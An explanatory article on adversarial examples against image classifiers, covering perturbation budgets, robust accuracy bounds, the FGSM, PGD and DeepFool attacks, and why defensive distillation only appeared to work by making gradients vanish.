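# Adversarial examples against image classifiers, and how attack tools test claims of robustness

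## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it although its true label is unchanged. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits and gave it a 7, which it labelled correctly with a confidence of 0.9986. When they shifted the pixels by at most 15 percent of the range from white to black, the network labelled the image a 1 with a confidence of 0.71, although a person can still easily read a digit changed by that amount.

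Neural networks trained in the ordinary way generally have this weakness, and more than 3,000 papers have tried to understand or remove it, according to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observes that most papers proposing a defence are soon shown to be wrong, typically because the inventors tested their own network badly and somebody else then attacked it properly. Measuring robustness, the ability of a network to keep giving the right label under small hostile changes to the image, has therefore become a hard problem in its own right.

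### The two test sets

Most of the measurements use one of two collections of small labelled images. MNIST holds handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels with values from 0 to 255. Half the digits come from employees of the US Census Bureau and half from high-school students. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, recommend it to people who want to try out learning methods with little data preparation. The error rates they list for the test images range from 12 percent for a simple linear classifier to 0.23 percent for a committee of 35 neural networks. Good networks read unaltered digits almost perfectly, so the difficulty of reading digits doesn't explain their failures on altered ones.

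CIFAR-10 is harder to classify than MNIST. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, split evenly among ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, so each image has 3,072 numbers, compared with 784 in MNIST. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, researchers at the University of Toronto developed the dataset in 2009 to evaluate programs that generate images, and it later became widely used to test classification.

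Small images are practical for testing robustness because an attack may have to run the network hundreds or thousands of times per image, and the methods that determine robustness exactly cannot handle large networks. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, lists MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet as the most widely used datasets, but warns that the first two are so small and simple that they are easy both to attack and to defend. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on larger images, though a defence that fails on 28-by-28 digits is unlikely to protect anything bigger.

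### Logits, loss and gradient

A neural network classifier takes the pixel values of an image as a list of numbers $x$ and computes one score, called a logit, for each class. With ten classes, the logits are $Z_1(x), \dots, Z_{10}(x)$, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit, $f(x) = \arg\max_k Z_k(x)$. To get probabilities, the network raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If one class's logit is 3 higher than another's, that class is about 20 times as probable.

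The loss $L(x, y)$ is a number that measures how badly the network does on an image $x$ whose true label is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$. It is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numerical settings, to lower the loss. It uses the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The same calculation can be done for the pixels while the weights stay fixed. The gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L(x, y)$, has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Anyone who can compute this gradient knows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to push the network towards a mistake.

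### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" and showed how to produce such images systematically. For an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they picked a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network answer $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l \ \text{ and } \ x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

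The last condition keeps the result a valid image. Solving this problem exactly is too hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label $l$, which gives a good approximate answer.

On MNIST, the altered images reduced the accuracy of the networks they were made for to 0 percent, though the digits remained perfectly legible. By comparison, the network still classified 51 percent of the images correctly when random noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits. A network can therefore tolerate large random changes yet fail under a tiny change found by deliberate search. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers, which are much simpler than deep networks, also have this weakness.

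Earlier in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues had used gradients to get malicious PDF files past classifiers trained to detect them, and to make a linear classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7 (*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*). Their work came out of computer security, where people had been studying spam filter evasion for about a decade.

### How much change to allow

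An attacker free to change anything could simply replace the picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7, and the network would be right to say 7. A claim of robustness therefore needs a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a stated norm. Two norms dominate. For a change $\delta$ with entries $\delta_i$,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

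The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, no matter how many others change. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change.

On MNIST the customary L∞ budget is 0.3, on a scale where 0 is background and 1 is full ink. A digit's shape survives even this large a change because most pixels are nearly pure background or nearly pure ink, and a background pixel can rise only to 0.3 while an ink pixel can fall only to 0.7. At 0.5 the attacker could turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier could tell them apart. Photographs have no such gap between ink and paper, and the customary L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is much smaller, at 8/255, or eight steps on the original scale of 0 to 255. For L2 on CIFAR-10, the RobustBench leaderboard, a public ranking of defended networks, uses 0.5. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) still test at these two CIFAR-10 values in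 *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*.

Each of the two CIFAR-10 budgets allows changes that the other forbids. Under L∞, the attacker may move all 3,072 values by eight steps, a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Under L2, the attacker may change a single colour value by 128 steps, which L∞ forbids. A network can therefore be robust under one budget and fragile under the other. Carlini and colleagues conclude that an attack breaks someone else's defence only if it stays within the budget stated for that defence.

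*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors can almost perfectly identify the images that the leaderboard's standard attack produces at that budget. It also argues that results on CIFAR-10 carry over poorly to higher-resolution images. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not confine themselves to a norm, but they defend these budgets, arguing that a network that fails under such small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. The criticisms matter most to people protecting a deployed system. A budget used to compare networks mainly has to make robustness claims precise enough for others to refute.

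### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every change the budget allows. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$,

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ \min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\right],$$

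where $p$ is 2 or ∞, $x_i+\delta$ must remain a valid image, and the bracket is worth 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum makes this a worst case. One bad change among all the allowed ones is enough to lose the image. Making no change at all is also allowed, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Trying every change is out of the question. At ε = 0.3 the number of altered versions of a single MNIST digit runs to more than 1,400 digits. Sampling at random does not help much either, as the experiment with noise suggests. Carlini and colleagues give the arithmetic for a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of catching even one failure. There is no clever shortcut in general, because computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note.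 (For NP-hard problems nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows.)

Attacks give an upper bound on a network's robustness, and mathematical proofs give a lower bound. If an attack finds one allowed change that makes the network misclassify an image, the network is not robust on that image, and anyone can check this by running the network once on the changed image. If the attack finds nothing, such a change may still exist, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the image is safe. Proving that requires a certificate, a mathematical proof that no allowed change alters the image's classification.

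Suppose that, of 100 test images, the network misclassifies 40 under attack, including those it gets wrong without any attack. Robust accuracy is then at most 60 percent. If a proof method certifies 35 of the images that the network classifies correctly, robust accuracy is at least 35 percent. The exact figure depends on the remaining 25 images, which the attack did not break and the proof method could not certify. A better attack or proof method could settle some of these and narrow the range.

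The upper bound can be very loose. Hummel and colleagues ran two attacks on one undefended MNIST network with a clean accuracy of 98.63 percent. At ε = 0.15, a one-step attack left 60.20 percent of the images correctly classified, while an attack that took twenty smaller steps left 32.47 percent. At the customary ε = 0.3, the figures were 1.72 and 0.41 percent. The bound can also be loose for networks trained to resist attacks. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), two attacks on one such MNIST network gave bounds more than 22 percentage points apart. Croce and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 defence whose inventors had reported 52.4 percent accuracy under attack. A standard set of attacks reduced this to 18.5 percent, and rerunning one of those attacks from more starting points reduced it to 7.4 percent.

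Biggio and colleagues encountered a simple form of this problem in 2013. In their experiments with PDF files, neural networks seemed much harder to evade than other classifiers because their output was almost flat over large regions. The gradient there was close to zero, so the attack's search stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that steered the search towards files resembling harmless ones, many more of the malicious files evaded detection.

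Because each attack can only tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy, it makes sense to combine the results of several attacks image by image. If one attack breaks images 1 to 25 of 100 and another breaks images 16 to 40, each alone gives a bound of 75 percent, but together they lower it to 60 percent. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, made this the recommended practice because the older habit of reporting only the most successful attack can greatly understate the true error rate.

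The robustness that a certificate proves is often well below the network's true robustness, especially if the network was not trained with certification in mind. A certificate also applies to only one image and, as Carlini and colleagues stress, guarantees nothing about new ones.

### Attacks, defences and repairs

The tightness of an upper bound depends partly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the network's weights and gradients. A black-box attack either uses only the network's outputs, which may be probabilities or just the predicted label, or creates adversarial examples on another network that may also fool the target. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues trained a stand-in classifier on only 100 files, a fifth of the original training set, and evaded the real one almost as often as with full knowledge of it. Robustness claims normally assume a white-box attacker,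 following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works.

Most people use an attack tool instead of writing their attacks from scratch. An attack tool is published software that runs attacks on whatever classifier the user supplies. Well-known examples are CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. A defence is any method meant to make a classifier robust, and most defences are applied during training. A repair is a defence that edits a trained network's weights, or adds parts to the network, to correct specific faults. A tailored attack, which researchers usually call an adaptive attack, is designed for a particular defence.

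The result of a robustness test also depends on when the attack ran. A saved adversarial set is a collection of adversarial images computed once, usually against the network before its repair, and then reused. A fresh attack computes new images against the current network. Szegedy and colleagues measured how much the results can differ, though they weren't studying repairs. The images they made for one MNIST network fooled it 100 percent of the time, but fooled networks with different layers or different training images only 5 to 26 percent of the time. Those images used the smallest changes the search could find, and larger changes fooled other networks more often. The other networks had no defence, and a fresh attack on any of them succeeded every time, but a test using only the saved images would have made them look 74 to 95 percent robust.

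## Attacking an unprotected classifier

A white-box attack on an ordinary network needs little more than the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Why small changes do so much damage is easiest to see in a classifier with no hidden layers, where the worst change has the same direction for every image.

### A linear score

Suppose a classifier separates 3s from 7s with a single score,

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b = \sum_i w_i x_i + b,$$

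where $w_i$ is the weight of pixel $i$ and $b$ is a constant. It answers 7 if the score is positive and 3 if it is negative. An attacker who wants the classifier to read a 7 as a 3 has to lower the score. Under an L∞ budget, the best way is to darken or brighten every pixel by the full ε: down where the weight is positive, up where it is negative. Pixel $i$ then lowers the score by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, and all the pixels together shift it by

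$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

No allowed change shifts the score further, and the limits on valid pixel values can only make the shift smaller.

If the weights for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image have an average size of 0.01 and ε is 0.1, the attack shifts the score by an average of 0.001 per pixel, or 0.784 in total. Random noise of the same strength shifts it far less, because the effects of different pixels mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the typical shift is 0.1 × 0.01 × √784 = 0.028, one twenty-eighth as much. The gap is wider for larger images. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph and weights of the same size, the attack shifts the score by 3.072, about 55 times the typical effect of noise.

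In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples in general. Earlier speculation had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. They argued that linear behaviour is enough if the input has many dimensions, because the shift grows with the number of pixels while the L∞ size of the change stays the same. Their linear classifier for 3s and 7s got 1.6 percent of the unaltered digits wrong, and 99 percent wrong after the worst change at ε = 0.25. To a person, the pattern of changes looks unrelated to 3s or 7s.

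### The fast gradient sign method

The loss of a neural network is not a linear function of the pixels, but over a small enough distance it is close to one:

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \nabla_x L(x, y) \cdot \delta.$$

The gradient now plays the part of the weights $w$. To raise the loss as much as this approximation allows, the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient entry:

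$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right).$$

To apply the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to an MNIST digit, the attacker runs the network once, computes the loss for the true label, and backpropagates to get the loss gradient for each of the 784 pixels. The attacker adds ε to pixels with a positive gradient and subtracts ε from those with a negative one, then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. Because FGSM ignores the size of each gradient entry, it changes pixels by the full ε even when they barely affect the loss. FGSM relies on a linear approximation that is exact for a linear classifier, where it finds the worst possible change within the ε limit.

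Attacking a CIFAR-10 photograph takes the same steps, but with 3,072 entries. Many CIFAR-10 networks first normalise the image by subtracting each colour channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A budget of 8/255 allows a different amount of change on that scale than on raw pixel values. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), which attacks both ordinary and specially trained networks, therefore converts each image back to raw pixel values, applies the attack and its limits, and normalises the image again before classification.

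In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM at ε = 0.25 to attack a simple linear classifier for all ten MNIST digits, which misclassified 99.9 percent of the altered images. A maxout network, a type of neural network built from linear pieces, misclassified 89.4 percent, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. They also reported an 87.15 percent error rate for a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.1, but they measured that ε on preprocessed pixels, so it is not comparable with the budgets used today.

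"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" presents the success of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient computation, as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. This is plausible because designers favour units that behave almost linearly, which make networks easier to train. One example is the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. But FGSM could work even if this explanation is wrong. It only needs the gradient at the original image to point in a useful direction, whether or not the network stays linear all the way to the altered image.

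*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation directly. A network of rectified linear units divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each. If the strict version of the explanation held, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. In practice they lay in different regions, and the straight line towards the FGSM image crossed significantly more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That seems right for the strict version, but a looser version survives. A count of regions does not measure how much the slope changes between them, and the loss could still rise steadily through many small changes of slope.

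### Projected gradient descent

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and uses the whole budget in a single step based on it. If the gradient changes along the way, the step can fail to fool the network. *DeepFool: A Simple and Accurate Method to Fool Deep Neural Networks*, which introduces an attack described below, reports that on some datasets the network still classified some images correctly after FGSM, even with a very large ε. One remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Kurakin and colleagues introduced an iterative version of FGSM in 2016.

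The form that became standard is projected gradient descent, or PGD, as used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For an L∞ budget it goes as follows:

1. Add to each pixel value of the original image $x$ a random number between −ε and ε. This gives the starting point $x^0$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image $x^t$ and move every pixel value by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
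3. If a value is now more than ε away from its original, set it back to the edge of the allowed range. Then do the same for values outside the valid range of pixels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, $T$.
5. If there is computing time to spare, start again from a new random point. The attack has broken the image if any of these runs ends in a wrong label.

Steps 2 and 3 make up the formula

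$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right),$$

in which Π stands for the corrections in step 3, known as the projection. (The attack climbs the loss; the word "descent" is there because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) For an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and projects by shrinking the whole change to length ε.

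If one colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph is 100 and the budget is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, the value may range from 92 to 108. With a step size of 1 and a random start at 103, it reaches 108 in five steps if its gradient entry stays positive, and the projection then holds it there. But the other 3,071 values are also changing, so after ten steps its gradient entry may turn negative and the value would move back down, whereas FGSM would have left it at 108.

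The step size and the number of steps together determine how far a pixel can travel. Crossing the whole allowed range, from −ε to +ε, takes a total distance of 2ε. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* sets the step size α to 2.5ε/T, so each pixel can cross the range once with 0.5ε left over. On CIFAR-10, with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255, each step is one unit on the scale of 255, as in the example. On MNIST, with 40 steps and a budget of 0.3, each step is about 0.019. If the steps are too short or too few, the attack stops before it has used the budget. If they are very long, pixels jump from one edge of the range to the other and cannot settle in between. Some later attacks adjust the step size automatically.

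Hummel and colleagues ran 20 steps of 0.01 at every budget, so a pixel could move at most 0.2 from its random start. At ε = 0.1, that is just enough to cross the whole allowed range. At ε = 0.2, a pixel cannot reach the edge of the range if it starts on the opposite side of its original value, and at ε = 0.3 even more starting points are too far away. Longer steps might well have lowered their PGD figures at the larger budgets.

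Extra steps bring diminishing returns. In repeated runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, Mądry and colleagues saw the loss rise quickly and then level off. Habibi and colleagues attacked their own defended CIFAR-10 network with different numbers of steps, using five random starts each time. At ε = 8/255, the network's accuracy was 79.80 percent after 10 steps, 77.90 after 20, 76.51 after 50 and 76.10 after 100.

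Restarting an attack from different random points can fool the classifier on different images, even when each run leaves about the same overall accuracy. When Hummel and colleagues repeated their attack at ε = 0.15 from five random starts, accuracy stayed between 32.36 and 32.54 percent. It is therefore useful to combine restarts image by image, just as with different attacks. On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, a single run of 40 steps left an accuracy of 93.2 percent at ε = 0.3. Increasing the steps to 100 lowered this to 91.8 percent, while 20 restarts of 40 steps lowered it to 90.4 percent. Using 20 restarts of 100 steps lowered it to 89.3 percent, but took 2,000 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM.

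The same group started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points within the budget, but their final losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. The group conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find changes that raise the loss much more than PGD's do. The experiment covered only the networks they examined, and it doesn't rule out a rare change with a much higher loss that gradient steps hardly ever reach.

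PGD's success also depends on the loss it maximizes. Preliminary experiments for *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* mistakenly used a loss that still contained a penalty term from training. The term did not affect which label the network gave, but it directly counteracted the attack, so the network looked much more robust than it was.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

FGSM and PGD as described so far are untargeted: they raise the loss for the true label, and any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ in advance and lowers the loss for that label instead. The one-step version is

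$$x' = x - \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, t)\right).$$

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) explains that, with cross-entropy, this raises the probability the network gives to the chosen label. The original search by Szegedy and colleagues targeted a chosen label in this way.

A targeted attack that succeeds on a correctly classified image also counts as an untargeted success, but an untargeted success may not reach a particular target. For example, a faint change may turn a 4 into a 9 even when every attempt to turn it into a 0 fails. Robust accuracy counts any wrong label as an error, so failure to reach one target is weak evidence of robustness. A tester can instead target each of the nine wrong classes and keep any attack that succeeds. This takes more computation, but it searches in directions that an untargeted attack may miss. On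 their defended MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues found targeted PGD slightly stronger than untargeted PGD. With 40 steps and one start each, accuracy was 92.7 percent under the targeted attack and 93.2 percent under the untargeted one.

### The nearest decision boundary

FGSM and PGD look for a mistake within a given budget. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) presents an attack of the same name that instead looks for the smallest change that produces a mistake. It works by estimating the distance to the nearest decision boundary, the surface on which the network is undecided between two classes.

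For the linear score, this distance has an exact formula. The boundary consists of all images with $s(x) = 0$. The shortest way there runs straight along $w$, and its L2 length is

$$\frac{|s(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

In the L∞ norm, the distance is $|s(x)| / \sum_i |w_i|$. In the earlier example, with 784 weights of size 0.01, an image whose score is 0.784 has an L∞ distance of 0.1 from the boundary and an L2 distance of 2.8.

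A network with ten classes has nine boundaries around each image, all of them curved. DeepFool treats them as flat, one step at a time. If the network's current label is $c$, the estimated L2 distance to the boundary with another class $k$ is

$$d_k = \frac{|Z_k(x) - Z_c(x)|}{\|\nabla Z_k(x) - \nabla Z_c(x)\|_2},$$

the gap between the two logits divided by the rate at which the best possible change closes it. The attack computes all nine distances, moves the image to the nearest of the nine flat boundaries, and checks the label. If the label is still $c$, it repeats the calculation from the new position. Because this procedure tends to end exactly on the boundary, DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1.02 to get the image across.

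The class with the second-highest logit may not have the nearest boundary. Suppose the logit for 4 is 1 higher than the logit for 3 and 2 higher than the logit for 9. If the gap with 3 closes at a rate of 1 per unit of distance and the gap with 9 at a rate of 4, the boundary with 3 is 1 unit away and the boundary with 9 is only half a unit away. DeepFool therefore moves the image towards 9. The attack is untargeted because it uses whichever wrong label requires the smallest change.

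DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. On a 2015 laptop, it took 0.11 seconds to attack a digit on an MNIST network called LeNet, while the search by Szegedy and colleagues took more than 4 seconds. DeepFool's changes were also slightly smaller, averaging 20 percent of the image's L2 length compared with 25 percent for the older search. On a CIFAR-10 network called Network in Network, both needed only a little over 2 percent. DeepFool's changes are not guaranteed to be the smallest possible, because each step is only the best one given a flat approximation.

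Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also reported that FGSM needed changes about five times as large as DeepFool's, but part of that gap comes from the way they compared the two. They gave FGSM one ε for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90 percent of them, so easy images received the same large change as hard ones. They also measured the changes in the L2 norm, which penalizes a method that moves every pixel by the same amount. In the L∞ norm, the change FGSM needed was only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's. The comparison still showed that measuring robustness with a weak attack can be misleading. When they trained the Network in Network further on FGSM images, measurements with FGSM exaggerated the resulting gain in robustness and missed an initial loss that appeared in measurements with DeepFool.

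PGD at ε = 0.1 gives only the share of images it could not break within that budget. A smallest-change attack gives a distance for every image, and these distances give an upper bound on robust accuracy at every budget. If the distances for four correctly classified images are 0.05, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.35, the bound is 75 percent at ε = 0.1 and 25 percent at ε = 0.3. Neither bound can be worked out from the average distance, 0.18. To get a similar curve from PGD, the attacker has to run it again at each budget, as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* does at 41 values of ε on MNIST and 35 on CIFAR-10. The advantage of PGD is that it devotes its whole search to the budget of interest, whereas DeepFool stops at the first boundary it crosses. The Carlini–Wagner attack, the subject of the next section, also looks for the smallest change, but searches more slowly and thoroughly.

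### What is left of the accuracy

The table gives the percentage accuracy of four undefended networks before and after FGSM and PGD attacks under an L∞ budget. The "MNIST CNN" is Hummel and colleagues' small network, which has two convolutional layers (these apply the same small filters all over the image). In *DeepProv* (2025), Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues attacked the other three networks before trying to repair them.

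| Network | Unaltered images | ε | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN | 98.63 | 0.05 | 95.03 | 93.90 |
| MNIST CNN | 98.63 | 0.10 | 84.62 | 75.14 |
| MNIST CNN | 98.63 | 0.20 | 27.89 | 6.02 |
| MNIST-DNN | 97.70 | up to 0.3 | 5.89 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR10-CNN | 81.47 | up to 0.3 | 11.84 | 3.30 |
| CIFAR10-ResNet18 | 87.94 | up to 0.3 | 11.08 | 3.14 |

The rows for the MNIST CNN show that the linear approximation holds at small ε. At ε = 0.02, accuracy is 97.67 percent under FGSM and 97.58 percent under 20-step PGD, so recomputing the gradient makes almost no difference. The gap grows to more than 9 percentage points at ε = 0.10 and almost 22 at ε = 0.20. Mądry and colleagues also observed that for small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same images as PGD.

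An ordinary MNIST network withstands a budget of 0.05 on most digits, but its accuracy collapses somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2, well short of the customary 0.3. The results for the ordinary convolutional network in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* are similar. It classifies 98.24 percent of unaltered digits correctly, but under 40 steps of PGD its accuracy is close to zero by a budget of about 0.2. The MNIST CNN in the table still has 6.02 percent accuracy at this budget, which may be partly due to the attack's short steps. At 0.3, one step is usually enough. FGSM, a single-step attack, reduced the accuracy of the undefended network of Mądry and colleagues from 99.2 to 6.4 percent.

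The CIFAR-10 rows need more caution. Ben Hmida and colleagues give the budget for all their attacks as at most 0.3, which is normal for MNIST but almost ten times the usual 8/255 for photographs. They also report two different figures for the unrepaired ResNet18 under PGD, 3.14 percent in one table and 7.15 percent in another. The rows confirm that the networks fail under large changes but don't show how they perform at 8/255.

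Habibi and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at the customary budget of 8/255. Their ResNet-50 classified 82.17 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 0.31 percent under attack. They used a stronger set of attacks built around PGD, so plain PGD might have left accuracy slightly higher. Results from attacks that search for the smallest successful change suggest that 8/255 is more than an attack needs. For the Network in Network, the L∞ version of DeepFool needed an average change of 0.008 relative to the largest value in the image. If that largest value is 255, the change is about two steps per colour value, a quarter of the customary budget.

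## Defensive distillation and the Carlini–Wagner attack

FGSM, PGD and DeepFool all follow gradients. Defensive distillation, a defence published in 2015, mainly made those gradients too small for the computer to store. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that it cut an attack's success rate from 95.89 to 0.45 percent on MNIST and from 87.89 to 5.11 percent on CIFAR-10. The next year, Carlini and Wagner defended networks in the same way and found adversarial examples for every image they tried (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2016).

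### Two networks and a temperature

Distillation began as a way to copy a large network into a smaller one. The second network learns from the probabilities that the first one computes, which carry more information than bare labels. For a badly written 7, the first network might give 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1, which tells the second that the two digits look alike. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size and adds a temperature $T$ to the step that turns logits into probabilities, known as the softmax:

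$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_k e^{Z_k(x)/T}}.$$

The ordinary softmax has $T = 1$. A class whose logit is 2 higher than another's is then 7.4 times as probable, but at $T = 100$ it is only 1.02 times as probable. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the usual labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record the probabilities.
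3. Train a second network, with the same layers and temperature, using those probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

Papernot and colleagues wanted a smoother network, one whose probabilities change little when a pixel does. Their argument rests on the derivative

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T}\, p_i \sum_k p_k \left(\frac{\partial Z_i}{\partial x_j} - \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_j}\right).$$

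If the logits stay fixed, a higher temperature makes the network's output less sensitive to changes in its input. Papernot and colleagues expected the weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but acknowledged that this needed further analysis. The defence lowered clean accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points on either test set and did not slow down the finished network.

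### The saliency-map attack

To test the defence, they used an attack of their own, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, had introduced. This saliency-map attack changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it measures a change by the number of altered pixels, known as the L0 norm. For a target label $t$ and each pair of pixels $p, q$, it computes

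$$\alpha = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{k \ne t} \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

Here α is the rate at which the target's logit rises as both pixels get brighter, and β is the combined rate for all the other classes. Among the pairs with positive α and negative β, the attack picks the one with the largest $-\alpha\beta$, sets both pixels to maximum brightness, and repeats. It uses pairs because very few single pixels meet both conditions. On an undefended MNIST network, it produced the chosen label in 97.10 percent of attempts and changed about 32 of the 784 pixels on average.

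To test the distilled networks, Papernot and colleagues took 100 images from each test set and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes. They stopped an attempt once it had altered more than 112 pixel values. On MNIST, the success rate fell from 91 percent at temperature 1 to 24.67 percent at 5, 1.34 percent at 20 and 0.45 percent at 100. On CIFAR-10, it fell more slowly, from 92.78 percent to 67, 18.23 and 5.11 percent at the same temperatures.

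They also estimated how much of an MNIST digit an attacker had to change, and reported that the average rose from 1.55 to as much as 14.08 percent of the pixels. But the attack stopped at 112 pixels, or 14.29 percent of the image, so the higher average probably reflects that limit more than the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

### Why the gradient vanished

Training at temperature 100 divides every logit by 100 before the softmax, so the network must learn logits about 100 times larger to produce confident outputs. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for a distilled one. The argument from the derivative assumed that the logits stayed fixed, but training had changed them. When the temperature is set back to 1, the larger logits enter the softmax without being divided by 100.

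Suppose a wrong class trails the right one by 2 on the ordinary scale. Its probability is then about 0.14 ($e^{-2}$) times that of the right class. On the distilled network the gap is 200, and $e^{-200}$ is about $10^{-87}$. 32-bit arithmetic can't hold positive numbers smaller than about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. This happens whenever the gap exceeds about 104, which is just over 1 on the ordinary scale.

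The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L(x, y) = \sum_{k \ne y} p_k \left(\nabla_x Z_k - \nabla_x Z_y\right).$$

Every term in the gradient contains the probability of a wrong class. If the computer rounds all these probabilities to zero, the gradient is zero and FGSM has no direction to move in. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out that multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change any label, so every adversarial example remains. Multiplying an undefended network's logits by 100 could therefore stop many gradient attacks without making the network more robust.

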